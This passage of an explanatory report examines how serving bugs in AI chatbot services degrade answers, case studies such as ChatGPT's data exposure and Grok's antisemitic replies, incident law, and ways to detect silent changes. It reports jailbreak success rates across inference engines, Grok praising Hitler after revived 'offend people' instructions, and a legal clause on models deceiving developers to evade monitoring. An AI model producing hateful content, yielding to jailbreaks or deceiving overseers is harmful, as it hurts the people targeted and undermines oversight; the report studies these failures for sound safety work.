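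Perrow's theory also doesn't excuse every failure in a complex system. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tried very hard to be safe, and rejects it for the Fukushima nuclear disaster because the plant's operator had ignored warnings. The 2025 misrouting seems closer to the far more common kind of accident that Perrow considers preventable. It didn't depend on a mysterious interaction, and once it affected many requests, a test through the live router had a good chance of revealing it.

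### Which bugs were unpredictable?

The four Anthropic bugs look quite different when the three senses of "hard to anticipate" are kept apart.

| Bug | Could engineers have foreseen it? | What would a test have needed? | Time until the first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | Yes, in kind | Many requests through the live router | 30 days |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | Yes, in kind | A check for out-of-place characters on the TPU servers | 8 days |
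| Compiler bug, 2025 | The faulty operation perhaps, but hardly its link to the workaround | A TPU, the right batch size and model configuration, and no workaround | 9 or 10 days |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning, 2026 | Yes | An idle session resumed for several turns, without the experiment that hid the bug | 15 days |

Only the compiler bug can reasonably be called unpredictable, and that applies to how it emerged, not to the defect itself. The main problem with the other three was a lack of testing. All four went undetected for a time, but the times in the last column are longer than that because they include diagnosis and repair. Anthropic took more than a week just to find and confirm the cause of the 2026 bug.

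Hindsight makes the second column look more certain than it is. Perrow points out that after an accident, investigators blame the conditions they find at the plant, but nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. AI companies likewise publish reports about changes that went wrong but seldom about similar changes that caused no trouble, so outsiders can't tell how often removing an old workaround leads to problems.

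## When a degraded answer becomes a harm

Most people who got a worse answer because of a serving bug lost some time and patience. A few software faults around chatbots did more damage, exposing people's payment details or causing a chatbot to praise Hitler in public. The amount of harm depends mostly on what the system was doing at the time and whether anyone could catch the result before it hurt someone, and has little to do with how complicated the mistake was.

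### From a fault to a harm

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid medicine to give a small child. The right dose is 5 ml, but a bug drops the most probable token and the chatbot answers 15 ml.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in the system, whether or not it is having any effect | Code that sometimes drops the top token |
| Failure | The system behaves differently from what its operator intended | The chatbot answers "15 ml" |
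| Hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm | Parents rely on the chatbot for doses while the bug is active |
| Incident | An event that does lead to harm | A parent gives 15 ml and the child falls ill |
| Harm | The injury or loss itself | The child's illness |

"Hazard" and "incident" follow the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and its experts and policymakers deliberated for over 18 months on the definitions, according to its article *Name it to tame it*. beSpacific, a research blog, quotes the definition of an incident. It covers any event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to one of four kinds of harm:

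- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A serving bug is a malfunction, so it can cause an incident under this definition. The definition also includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, such as when a person trusts a wrong answer and acts on it.

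A hazard can exist before anything fails. When OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) noted that failed age checks could let millions of minors see explicit content. In its monitor of AI incidents, the OECD treated the plan as something that could plausibly cause psychological harm, although OpenAI had delayed the feature. Some failures, however, are not hazards. If a bug makes a chatbot name Sydney as the capital of Australia during a pub quiz, the error could not plausibly lead to any of the four kinds of harm.

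### Who bears the loss

Whether a bug causes an incident depends on how many answers it makes wrong, how many people act on them, and how often that causes harm. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines in a month, and a bug affects 0.8% of the answers, or 8,000. If it turns a quarter of those from right to wrong, 2,000 people get a wrong answer. If one in ten acts on it, and one in a hundred of those gets hurt, the bug injures two people.

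Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of these questions wrong even when everything works. At the same injury rate, those 20,000 wrong answers injure 20 people. Someone injured that month who knows only that the service had a bug has about a 9% chance of having been injured because of it. But if the company's records show that the question went to a faulty server, the chance rises to about 93%, because the bug spoiled 2,000 answers on those servers and only about 160 would have been wrong anyway.

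The injured person usually has no access to such records. If the fault is intermittent, asking the same question again may bring the right answer, which leaves the user with nothing to show the company. If the company hasn't announced the fault, the user also has no reason to check answers more carefully than usual. Businesses that build products on someone else's model also can't see the fault, even though their customers complain to them about it. So by default the loss stays with whoever relied on the answer, or with a third person who never used the system.

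### Payment details shown to strangers

In the oldest and best-explained case of harm, some ChatGPT users in March 2023 could see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user information from a cache.

The library kept a pool of connections to the cache and reused them for different requests. Suppose Ana opens her account page and the server asks the cache for her details, but something cancels the request before the server collects the reply. Ana's details then stay in the connection. When Ben opens his page and the server reuses that connection, it may collect Ana's details instead of his.

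In most cases the mix-up caused an error, and the user had to try again. The more harmful outcome occurred when the leftover data happened to match the type the server expected, because the server then accepted it as valid. The defect in the library had little effect until 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests.

Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but never full card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's data reached anyone else, because a stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. The 1.2% therefore counts the subscribers at risk, of whom a smaller,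 unknown number lost privacy.

The cause is well established because OpenAI identified the faulty code, fixed it with the library's maintainers and explained why it failed. The fault was in the software around the model, not in the weights. Strictly speaking, it was not an inference-time bug, because the cache held account information and the model's answers were unaffected. But the KV-cache bugs described earlier could mix up the contents of conversations in much the same way.

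OpenAI also combined several sources of data to work out whose information the bug might have exposed, and then contacted those people. A company can identify the people affected by a leak more easily than those affected by a drop in quality, because a credit card number that reaches the wrong account is clearly a mistake, while a mediocre answer might have been just as mediocre without the bug.

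### Grok's revived instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes in public replies on the social network X. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the update unexpectedly restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours.

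Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one of the revived instructions told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together, these instructions could lead Grok to answer an extremist post with more extremist content. xAI froze Grok's public account, though people could still use the chatbot privately, and later removed the old code.

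If this account is right, Grok had an inference-time bug in its harness. The software assembled a prompt that its operator had not intended, and the weights then processed it normally. The weights still mattered, since a model trained to resist hateful requests more firmly might have ignored the tone of the posts. Musk first explained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which points to this weakness.

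xAI's own account is the only evidence outsiders have of the cause. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which appears on US Senator John Hickenlooper's website, asks the company about another update, released on 4 July, and whether tests before that release had shown warning signs. It also raises a May episode in which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". xAI promised then that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. Two such failures in two months suggest that xAI could have foreseen at least the general kind of problem.

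The harm fell largely on people who had not asked Grok anything, and some of it outlasted the update. Willison (2025) reproduces a later statement in which xAI described a separate problem with Grok 4. When users asked for the model's surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. xAI reduced the problem by changing prompts. This problem occurred without any old instructions, because the web search was working but found the wrong thing.

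### Sexual content for minors' accounts

In April 2025 the news site TechCrunch registered ChatGPT accounts for fictional teenagers and got the chatbot to write graphic sexual content, even for a supposed 13-year-old. According to Villpress' *OpenAI Addresses Bug Allowing Minors to Generate Explicit Content in ChatGPT*, the chatbot also encouraged these accounts to ask for more. OpenAI's rules forbade this. A spokesperson quoted by htxt.co.za said that "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines" and that a fix was on the way.

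The word "bug" could describe a fault in the serving software or in the model's training. The harness might have failed to pass the user's age to the model, or a filter might have stopped working, and either would be an inference-time bug. But OpenAI had also loosened its content rules earlier, and a model trained to be more permissive might have written such content even when given the user's age, which would be a training failure. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI also updated GPT-4o's weights that month. OpenAI published no test that replayed the requests with the same weights while making sure that the age reached the model. If the model had refused in such a test, the serving software was at fault.

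TechCrunch's tests used fictional accounts, so they demonstrated a hazard, not an incident. Real teenagers may well have received similar replies. They would have had little reason to report them, and their parents might never have known.

### Election answers and safeguards that may have been off

In one case from the 2026 US midterm elections, even whether there was a fault is disputed. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

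National Public Radio (NPR) asked the companies for comment. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the testers had done part of their work through the company's API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web responses in a separate internal check and found them similar.

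Several of these safeguards lie outside the weights. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a system prompt on Claude.ai, a banner that directs people to a nonpartisan voting service, and web search for facts newer than the model's training data. The banner might stop someone from relying on a wrong answer, though it can't make the answer more accurate. Web search can improve the answer, and in Anthropic's tests that spring, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

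If Claude had searched that often during the October test, missing searches could explain at most about eight wrong answers in a hundred, far fewer than one in three. If the API test ran without search, missing searches could explain many more. The testers' comparison is evidence against this, but the announcement did not include its details, so the cause remains uncertain.

Missing safeguards would not by themselves make this a bug. Developers who use the API normally supply their own prompts and interface, so Claude.ai's banner is absent there by design. The same weights could produce a reasonably safe product in one setting and a less safe one in another, with both working as their engineers specified.

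Wrong voting information can do irreparable damage, because a person who misses a registration deadline can't vote in that election. It could also reach many people. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. At that rate, a fault that disabled web search for a random 1% of users would have affected at least 500 of these conversations for every million US conversations that day. But the study of the seven services counted wrong answers and didn't measure whether they led to lost votes, so it is evidence only of a risk of harm.

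| Case | Is the cause established? | Were the weights unchanged? | Hazard or incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure, March 2023 | Yes, down to the faulty code | The model was not involved | An incident for a few people, a hazard for many |
| Minors' accounts, April 2025 | No, OpenAI only called it a bug | Unknown | A hazard, shown with test accounts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Only by xAI's own account | Probably, if that account is right | An incident |
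| Election answers, October 2026 | No, the company and the testers disagree | Nobody suggested they differed | A hazard |

### Does the engine change how safe a model is?

A serving fault could weaken a model's refusals without affecting any separate safeguard. Suppose a model is responding to a dangerous request, and the probabilities for its first token are 96% for "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), 3% for "Sure" and 1% for "Sorry". If a bug drops the most likely token, the reply starts with "Sure" three times out of four. The model might still refuse later in the reply, but it would have to contradict its opening.

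Pape and colleagues compared six inference engines by running two models on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether people can get around a model's refusals. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time in Ollama, 51.8% in vLLM, and between 47.1% and 48.9% in the other four engines. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 2.0% in all six.

The gap between engines is large enough to take seriously, but it has several possible explanations. It shrinks to 4.7 points when Ollama is excluded. Ollama's hidden defaults also made the DeepSeek model much worse at mathematics, so some attacks may have failed under Ollama because the model answered poorly, not because it refused. vLLM was the only engine that made the model more vulnerable than it was under the Transformers reference, by 2.9 points.

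The DeepSeek model was also weak against attacks, about half of which succeeded whichever engine ran it. Such a model is probably close to the line between refusing and complying on many requests, so a tiny numerical difference can switch it from one to the other. Llama refused so consistently that the choice of engine made no difference.

The test was also small. JailbreakBench is built around 100 harmful requests, so the largest gap is about nine requests. Suppose the attack succeeded only in the first of two engines on 17 requests and only in the second on 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, and more often for the most extreme pair among six engines.

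Safety test results from one engine may therefore not carry over exactly to another. Researchers can't estimate from this experiment how much a leading commercial model would change, because those models are far larger and usually run behind additional filters. That would require repeating the experiment on several strong models with many more requests, and including engines with known bugs as well as correct ones.

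### What the law requires

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both define legal categories of AI incidents, with thresholds well above a poor answer.

Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
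- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's main duties in this area fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These providers must do post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. They must also report a serious incident once they have established that their system caused it or reasonably may have. The general deadline is 15 days after they learn of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

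These duties depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU originally scheduled for 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers need to check which date now applies to their product. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

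A bug that makes many answers slightly worse is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms, and that link may be nearly impossible to show for any one person, as the one-in-eleven example illustrates. Post-market monitoring is the more useful duty for such a bug, because a provider who tracks performance may notice the decline before anyone gets hurt. But an ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so this duty wouldn't cover most of the bugs described so far.

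The same test applies to a disabled safeguard, but the link to a harm is often clearer. If a caching fault in a high-risk system showed one person's file to another, the provider would have a strong reason to treat it as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, because data protection is a fundamental right under EU law. If a filter failed for a week but let nothing harmful through, the failure would not be a serious incident.

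California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the very large amount of computation used to train them. It defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
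- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers have to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

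| | A bug that slightly worsens many answers | A bug that disables a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | A hazard if people use the answers for something risky | A hazard as soon as the safeguard is off |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident only if it causes a listed harm, which is hard to trace | A serious incident only if it causes a listed harm, which is easier to trace |
| California's SB 53 | Almost never a critical safety incident | A critical safety incident only if, for example, catastrophic harm follows |

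None of the four cases above would have met California's definition. A serving bug that switched off a filter against biological weapons requests wouldn't meet it either if engineers repaired the filter before anyone misused the model. SB 53 also puts the duty to report on the developer, so a separate company that runs an open model on a faulty engine generally wouldn't have to report.

### Should lower quality count as harm?

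People who think a degraded answer should count as a harm can point to real losses. Customers pay for a certain quality of service, and small losses add up. If a silent error wastes ten minutes for each of 100,000 programmers, they lose nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The OECD definition includes harm to property, which could be read to cover the money lost. Users also can't protect themselves from a decline that nobody has told them about.

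The main objection is that this would make almost everything an incident. Correct serving software also changes answers, and in the caching experiment described earlier it made some of them wrong, which nobody would call a harmful event. An incident database that recorded every dip in quality would make it hard to find the cases in which someone was injured. It is also unclear what to measure the loss against, since few companies promise a particular level of accuracy.

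The objection is convincing for incident reports. A customer who paid for a good coding agent and got a poor one has a complaint about value for money, which is better suited to contracts and consumer law than to safety reporting. The case for treating lower quality as a hazard is much stronger, because a company that serves millions of people can't know what all of them are doing with the answers. The OECD lets governments decide how broadly to apply its terms, so they could set a threshold based on how long a decline lasts, how many requests it affects and whether people use the system for risky work. Two weeks of bad code would then be a hazard for someone writing insulin pump software, but a commercial loss for someone building a recipe website.

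## What testing and monitoring can catch

A company can't fix a silent error or warn anyone about it until somebody notices that the answers have got worse. Its engineers can inspect the inference engine, make its output exactly repeatable and test the live service. Customers usually see only the answers, although some services also show the probabilities behind them.

### Tracing bad output to one component

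Engineers who know that an engine gives poor answers still have to find the faulty part. Ekka, a tool by Gu and colleagues, automates this search. An engineer supplies the model, some prompts that show the problem, and the settings for both the suspect engine and a reference implementation such as Transformers. Ekka runs the model in both programs and records the numbers that each component outputs. It then takes four steps:

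1. It matches the components. This is harder than it sounds, because two programs may divide the same model differently. Part of the attention step uses three components in Transformers but only one in vLLM. Components with the same name may also do different jobs, so a language model reads the source code before it decides which ones correspond.
2. It aligns their outputs. The language model writes a short program that puts both sets of numbers into the same shape. In one example, three components in Transformers output 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers for each token, and the program joins them to match the 2,048 numbers from vLLM's single component.
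3. It calculates an error ratio for each matched pair.
4. It looks for the earliest component where the ratio rises and stays high.

The error ratio is

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $X_T$ is the component's output in the suspect engine and $X_R$ is its output in the reference, both in a low-precision format such as bf16. $Y_R$ is the reference's output in full precision. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

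Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and the reference gives (1, 2) in full precision and (1.003, 1.996) in low precision. The reference's rounding errors are 0.003 and −0.004, so the denominator of $R$ is 0.005. If the suspect engine outputs (1.004, 2.003), its error is also 0.005 and $R$ is 1, so it is as accurate as ordinary rounding allows. If it outputs (1.06, 1.92), its error is 0.1 and $R$ is 20. Ekka treats any $R$ above 1.5 as suspicious.

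A faulty component passes bad numbers to every component after it, so the highest ratio may be far from the cause. If the ratios in order are 1.0, 1.1, 4.0, 1.0, 1.2, 9.0, 8.5 and 9.3, the 4.0 is probably an alignment mistake, because the next component is back to normal. The component with 9.0 is the most likely source of the fault, because the lasting rise begins there.

Gu and colleagues tested the diagnostic tool Ekka on 17 known bugs in vLLM and SGLang. Ekka found the faulty component on the first attempt 80% of the time, and within five attempts 88% of the time. Each attempt could name three suspected components, so its top guess may have been right less often. Two general-purpose coding agents given the same bug reports did worse. A diagnosis cost about $30 on average.

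Ekka also diagnosed four bugs from reports that were still open, and developers confirmed all four. In one, an image model drew garbled text because SGLang used the wrong formula to rescale numbers. Another, a kernel fault that affected a Qwen model, is also in the set of 17, so it adds little independent evidence.

Ekka can't detect that a problem exists, because it needs prompts that already show one. It also needs a trustworthy reference and an error that appears in both the original service and the test run. It would miss a router that sends requests to the wrong servers, because it only examines how the model runs after a request has arrived.

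### Making answers repeatable

Faults would be easier to spot if the same request always produced the same answer. Ordinary inference engines can't guarantee this, because their rounding depends on the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) reports that changing only the load on an SGLang server changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

Deterministic inference removes this variation with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In the earlier example, where the sum of 100 and three 0.4s came to 100 or 101 depending on the batch, a batch-invariant kernel could split the sum every time and always get 101. But in large batches, where all the cores are already busy, splitting the sum only adds an extra step.

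Attention needs more care, because the number of cached tokens grows during a conversation. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep four cores busy, and choose a different number of pieces under a different load. Thinking Machines' solution is to fix the size of the pieces at, for example, 256 tokens, so that 1,000 tokens always split into three full pieces and one of 232, whatever the load.

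Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic inference as an option. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which developers have tested it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says users can also repeat random sampling by sending a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The mode is off by default.

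These modes don't yet remove every difference. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete lists of token scores bit by bit while varying the batch and how the engine split the prompt and used the cache. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma 3 4B, both engines' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. In one vLLM setup, only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches matched. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, though Gemma 2 is.

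Qin and colleagues built their own engine, also called Vosti, and used a computer to check proofs about its behaviour. The proofs show that, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler, cached results always equal those the engine would get by recalculating from scratch. This would rule out mistakes like the one in vLLM where the data for "job" overwrote the data for "is". Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

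### The cost in speed

The main objection to deterministic inference has been that it is slow. In a 2025 test of a small Qwen model, Thinking Machines took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of its batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

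One customer's request can also slow down the other requests in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%.

Two papers from the second half of 2026 propose methods with less overhead. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that batch-invariant kernels could cut a service's output by up to 74%. Their alternative keeps the faster, ordinary kernels but gives them batches of constant size. It processes each new prompt alone, then fills any empty places in the decode batch with dummy requests. For one step with 32 requests, ordinary kernels took 19.4 milliseconds, batch-invariant kernels 88.4 and CoRun 32.6.

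Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the problem arises because the engine switches between them as the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that determine which kernel the engine chooses. On two models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' built-in deterministic modes. However, operators have to tune it for their own traffic, because settings meant for a different workload could make it about four times slower.

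With an overhead of 4% to 17%, many more operators could run deterministically all the time. They could save a set of requests, repeat them after every software update, and investigate any token that changed. A changed token wouldn't prove there was a bug, since a new kernel may round differently.

Unchanged output doesn't prove an engine is correct, either. An engine with the Gemma 3 attention fault could give $100 as the total for the $29 food order every time. The guarantee also applies to only one setup at a time. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that answers will match across different chips or kernel versions, so a company with three kinds of chip could give three different answers to the same question.

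### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic responded to the 2025 bugs with measures closely tied to what had gone wrong. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which should catch errors like the Thai greeting that appeared in an English answer. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run continuous quality tests on its live servers, which could reveal misrouting.

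Besides running the hardware tests described earlier, OpenAI looked for faults in Codex by testing every version of its command-line program from 0.40 onward. It found no decline, which helped to rule out the program on users' computers as the cause. Engineers also reviewed more than 100 code changes to the software that passes requests to the model. OpenAI promised to keep all its staff on the customers' setup until the investigation ended, and it created a permanent team to monitor how well Codex works in practice.

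Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026, an early test of Anthropic's promises that had mixed results. According to Anthropic, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first, much as in 2025. Specific examples from users again helped engineers find the causes. But all three causes were in the harness, while the 2025 remedies had mostly concerned the inference layer. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the inference layer was working, which may reflect better monitoring there. A live test that sends fresh questions to the API would not have found the bug that kept erasing Claude's reasoning, because that bug appeared only in resumed Claude Code sessions.

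Anthropic then promised a second set of measures, starting with having more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code. Changes that might make the model less capable would go through broader evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. The company also began giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code.

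A gradual rollout lets engineers compare two groups of users at the same time. If people start asking harder questions that week, both groups are affected, and a difference between them still points to the new software. The comparison can't help if nobody measures the right thing, and detecting a small difference takes many answers, as the earlier calculations show. A soak period has to be long enough for rare situations to arise. Wider use of the public build would have helped only partly in 2026, because the display experiment described earlier mostly hid the reasoning bug there too.

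There is less evidence about OpenAI's testing and monitoring. The malformed responses from GPT-5.6 Terra lasted hours, whereas complaints about Codex had gone on for weeks. The quicker resolution might reflect better monitoring, but malformed text is also much easier to notice than slightly worse code. Outsiders will always find it hard to judge these measures, because a fault caught by a test before release usually leaves no public trace.

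### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can sample a service regularly and check whether its output has changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. They compared samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

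For example, if 40% of the old reviews and 46% of the new ones fall below a certain level of positivity, the gap at that level is six percentage points. Dima and colleagues generated 2,000 reviews per OpenAI model. With two samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap above about 4.3 points only 5% of the time. Testing ten features gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the threshold for each should rise to about 5.5 points.

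Simple features like these were enough to distinguish between language models. But replacing a whole model is a much bigger change than most serving bugs, and an engine that occasionally gets a digit wrong might not change the tone or vocabulary of a review.

Token probabilities can reveal smaller changes at a much lower cost. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them over many requests before comparing two periods:

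$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert a_i - b_i \rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of distinct tokens, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. If two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in the first period and −0.56 and −1.06 in the second, $S$ is (0.06 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this difference, the method repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and counts how often $S$ is at least as large.

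In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single small step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, the probabilities had stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Also, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers,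 returned log probabilities.

### Questions on the edge between two answers

A later method needs only the output tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied for first place. At a very low temperature, such a prompt is extremely sensitive to small changes. If a change raises one token's logit by $\delta$ above the other's, the probability of that token becomes

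$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, so a few requests are enough to see that one of the two answers has almost disappeared. A prompt for which one token is clearly the most likely would not reveal the change, because the model would choose the same token before and after it.

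To find border inputs, the researchers sent each of many very short prompts three times at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one border input at 78% of 131 endpoints. The search failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token the model produced.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The best-confirmed change was a deliberate replacement rather than a bug. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

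This method would probably have missed the misrouting of Claude requests. Each daily check sends five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, there was about an 11% chance that any of the 15 would reach a wrong server. Even at 16%, only two or three would be expected to reach one, too few to make one of two tied answers disappear. Sticky routing could also hide the fault by sending all the tester's requests to healthy servers.

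### Different companies, same open weights

Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so customers can often choose between hosts. The hosts' results can differ, as Gao and colleagues found with services for Llama models.

Hosts also change what they serve over time, even when a model's weights are public. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in 2025, 34 affected open-weight models. This doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than closed ones, because most of the endpoints they tracked ran open-weight models. The rate of suspected changes ranged from none in nearly seven years of combined tracking at OpenAI to about 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks.

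Border inputs give a rough idea of how similar hosts are. Chauvin and colleagues found that if a prompt was a border input at one host, the odds that it was also one at another host of the same model were 2.4 times higher than otherwise. They found almost no connection between different models. Hosts of the same weights are therefore similar but far from interchangeable at this level of detail. Tiny rounding differences could explain much of the variation between them, and most of those differences would never affect a user.

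When a model's weights are open, customers can run it themselves and compare the provider's outputs with their own. If they use the right template, precision and sampling settings, this comparison can reveal faults that were already present when monitoring began, which a monitor that only detects changes would miss.

### What a customer can prove

Statistical tests can provide strong evidence that a service's output has changed, but most complaints involve further claims.

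| Claim | Evidence needed | Can a customer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The output has changed | Samples from before and after | Yes, if sampling began before the change |
| The answers have got worse | Graded answers to the same tasks from both periods | Yes, with enough tasks |
| A host's output differs from the published weights | A trusted run of those weights | Only for open models |
| A bug caused the difference | The provider's code, settings and records of changes | Usually not |
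| A bug spoiled one particular answer | A record of which server produced it, and a replay | Usually not |

A provider could also defeat the cheapest tests by recognising a prompt such as "x" and returning a saved response. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this might create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if anyone found out. Ordinary product rules can also interfere with testing. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which blocked checks that asked for only one.

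Deterministic serving could let customers of open models check a host's outputs. If the host published its exact setup and the seed for each request, a customer with the same hardware could rerun a disputed answer and compare every token. A mismatch would show that the host had not run the model as described, whether by mistake or on purpose.
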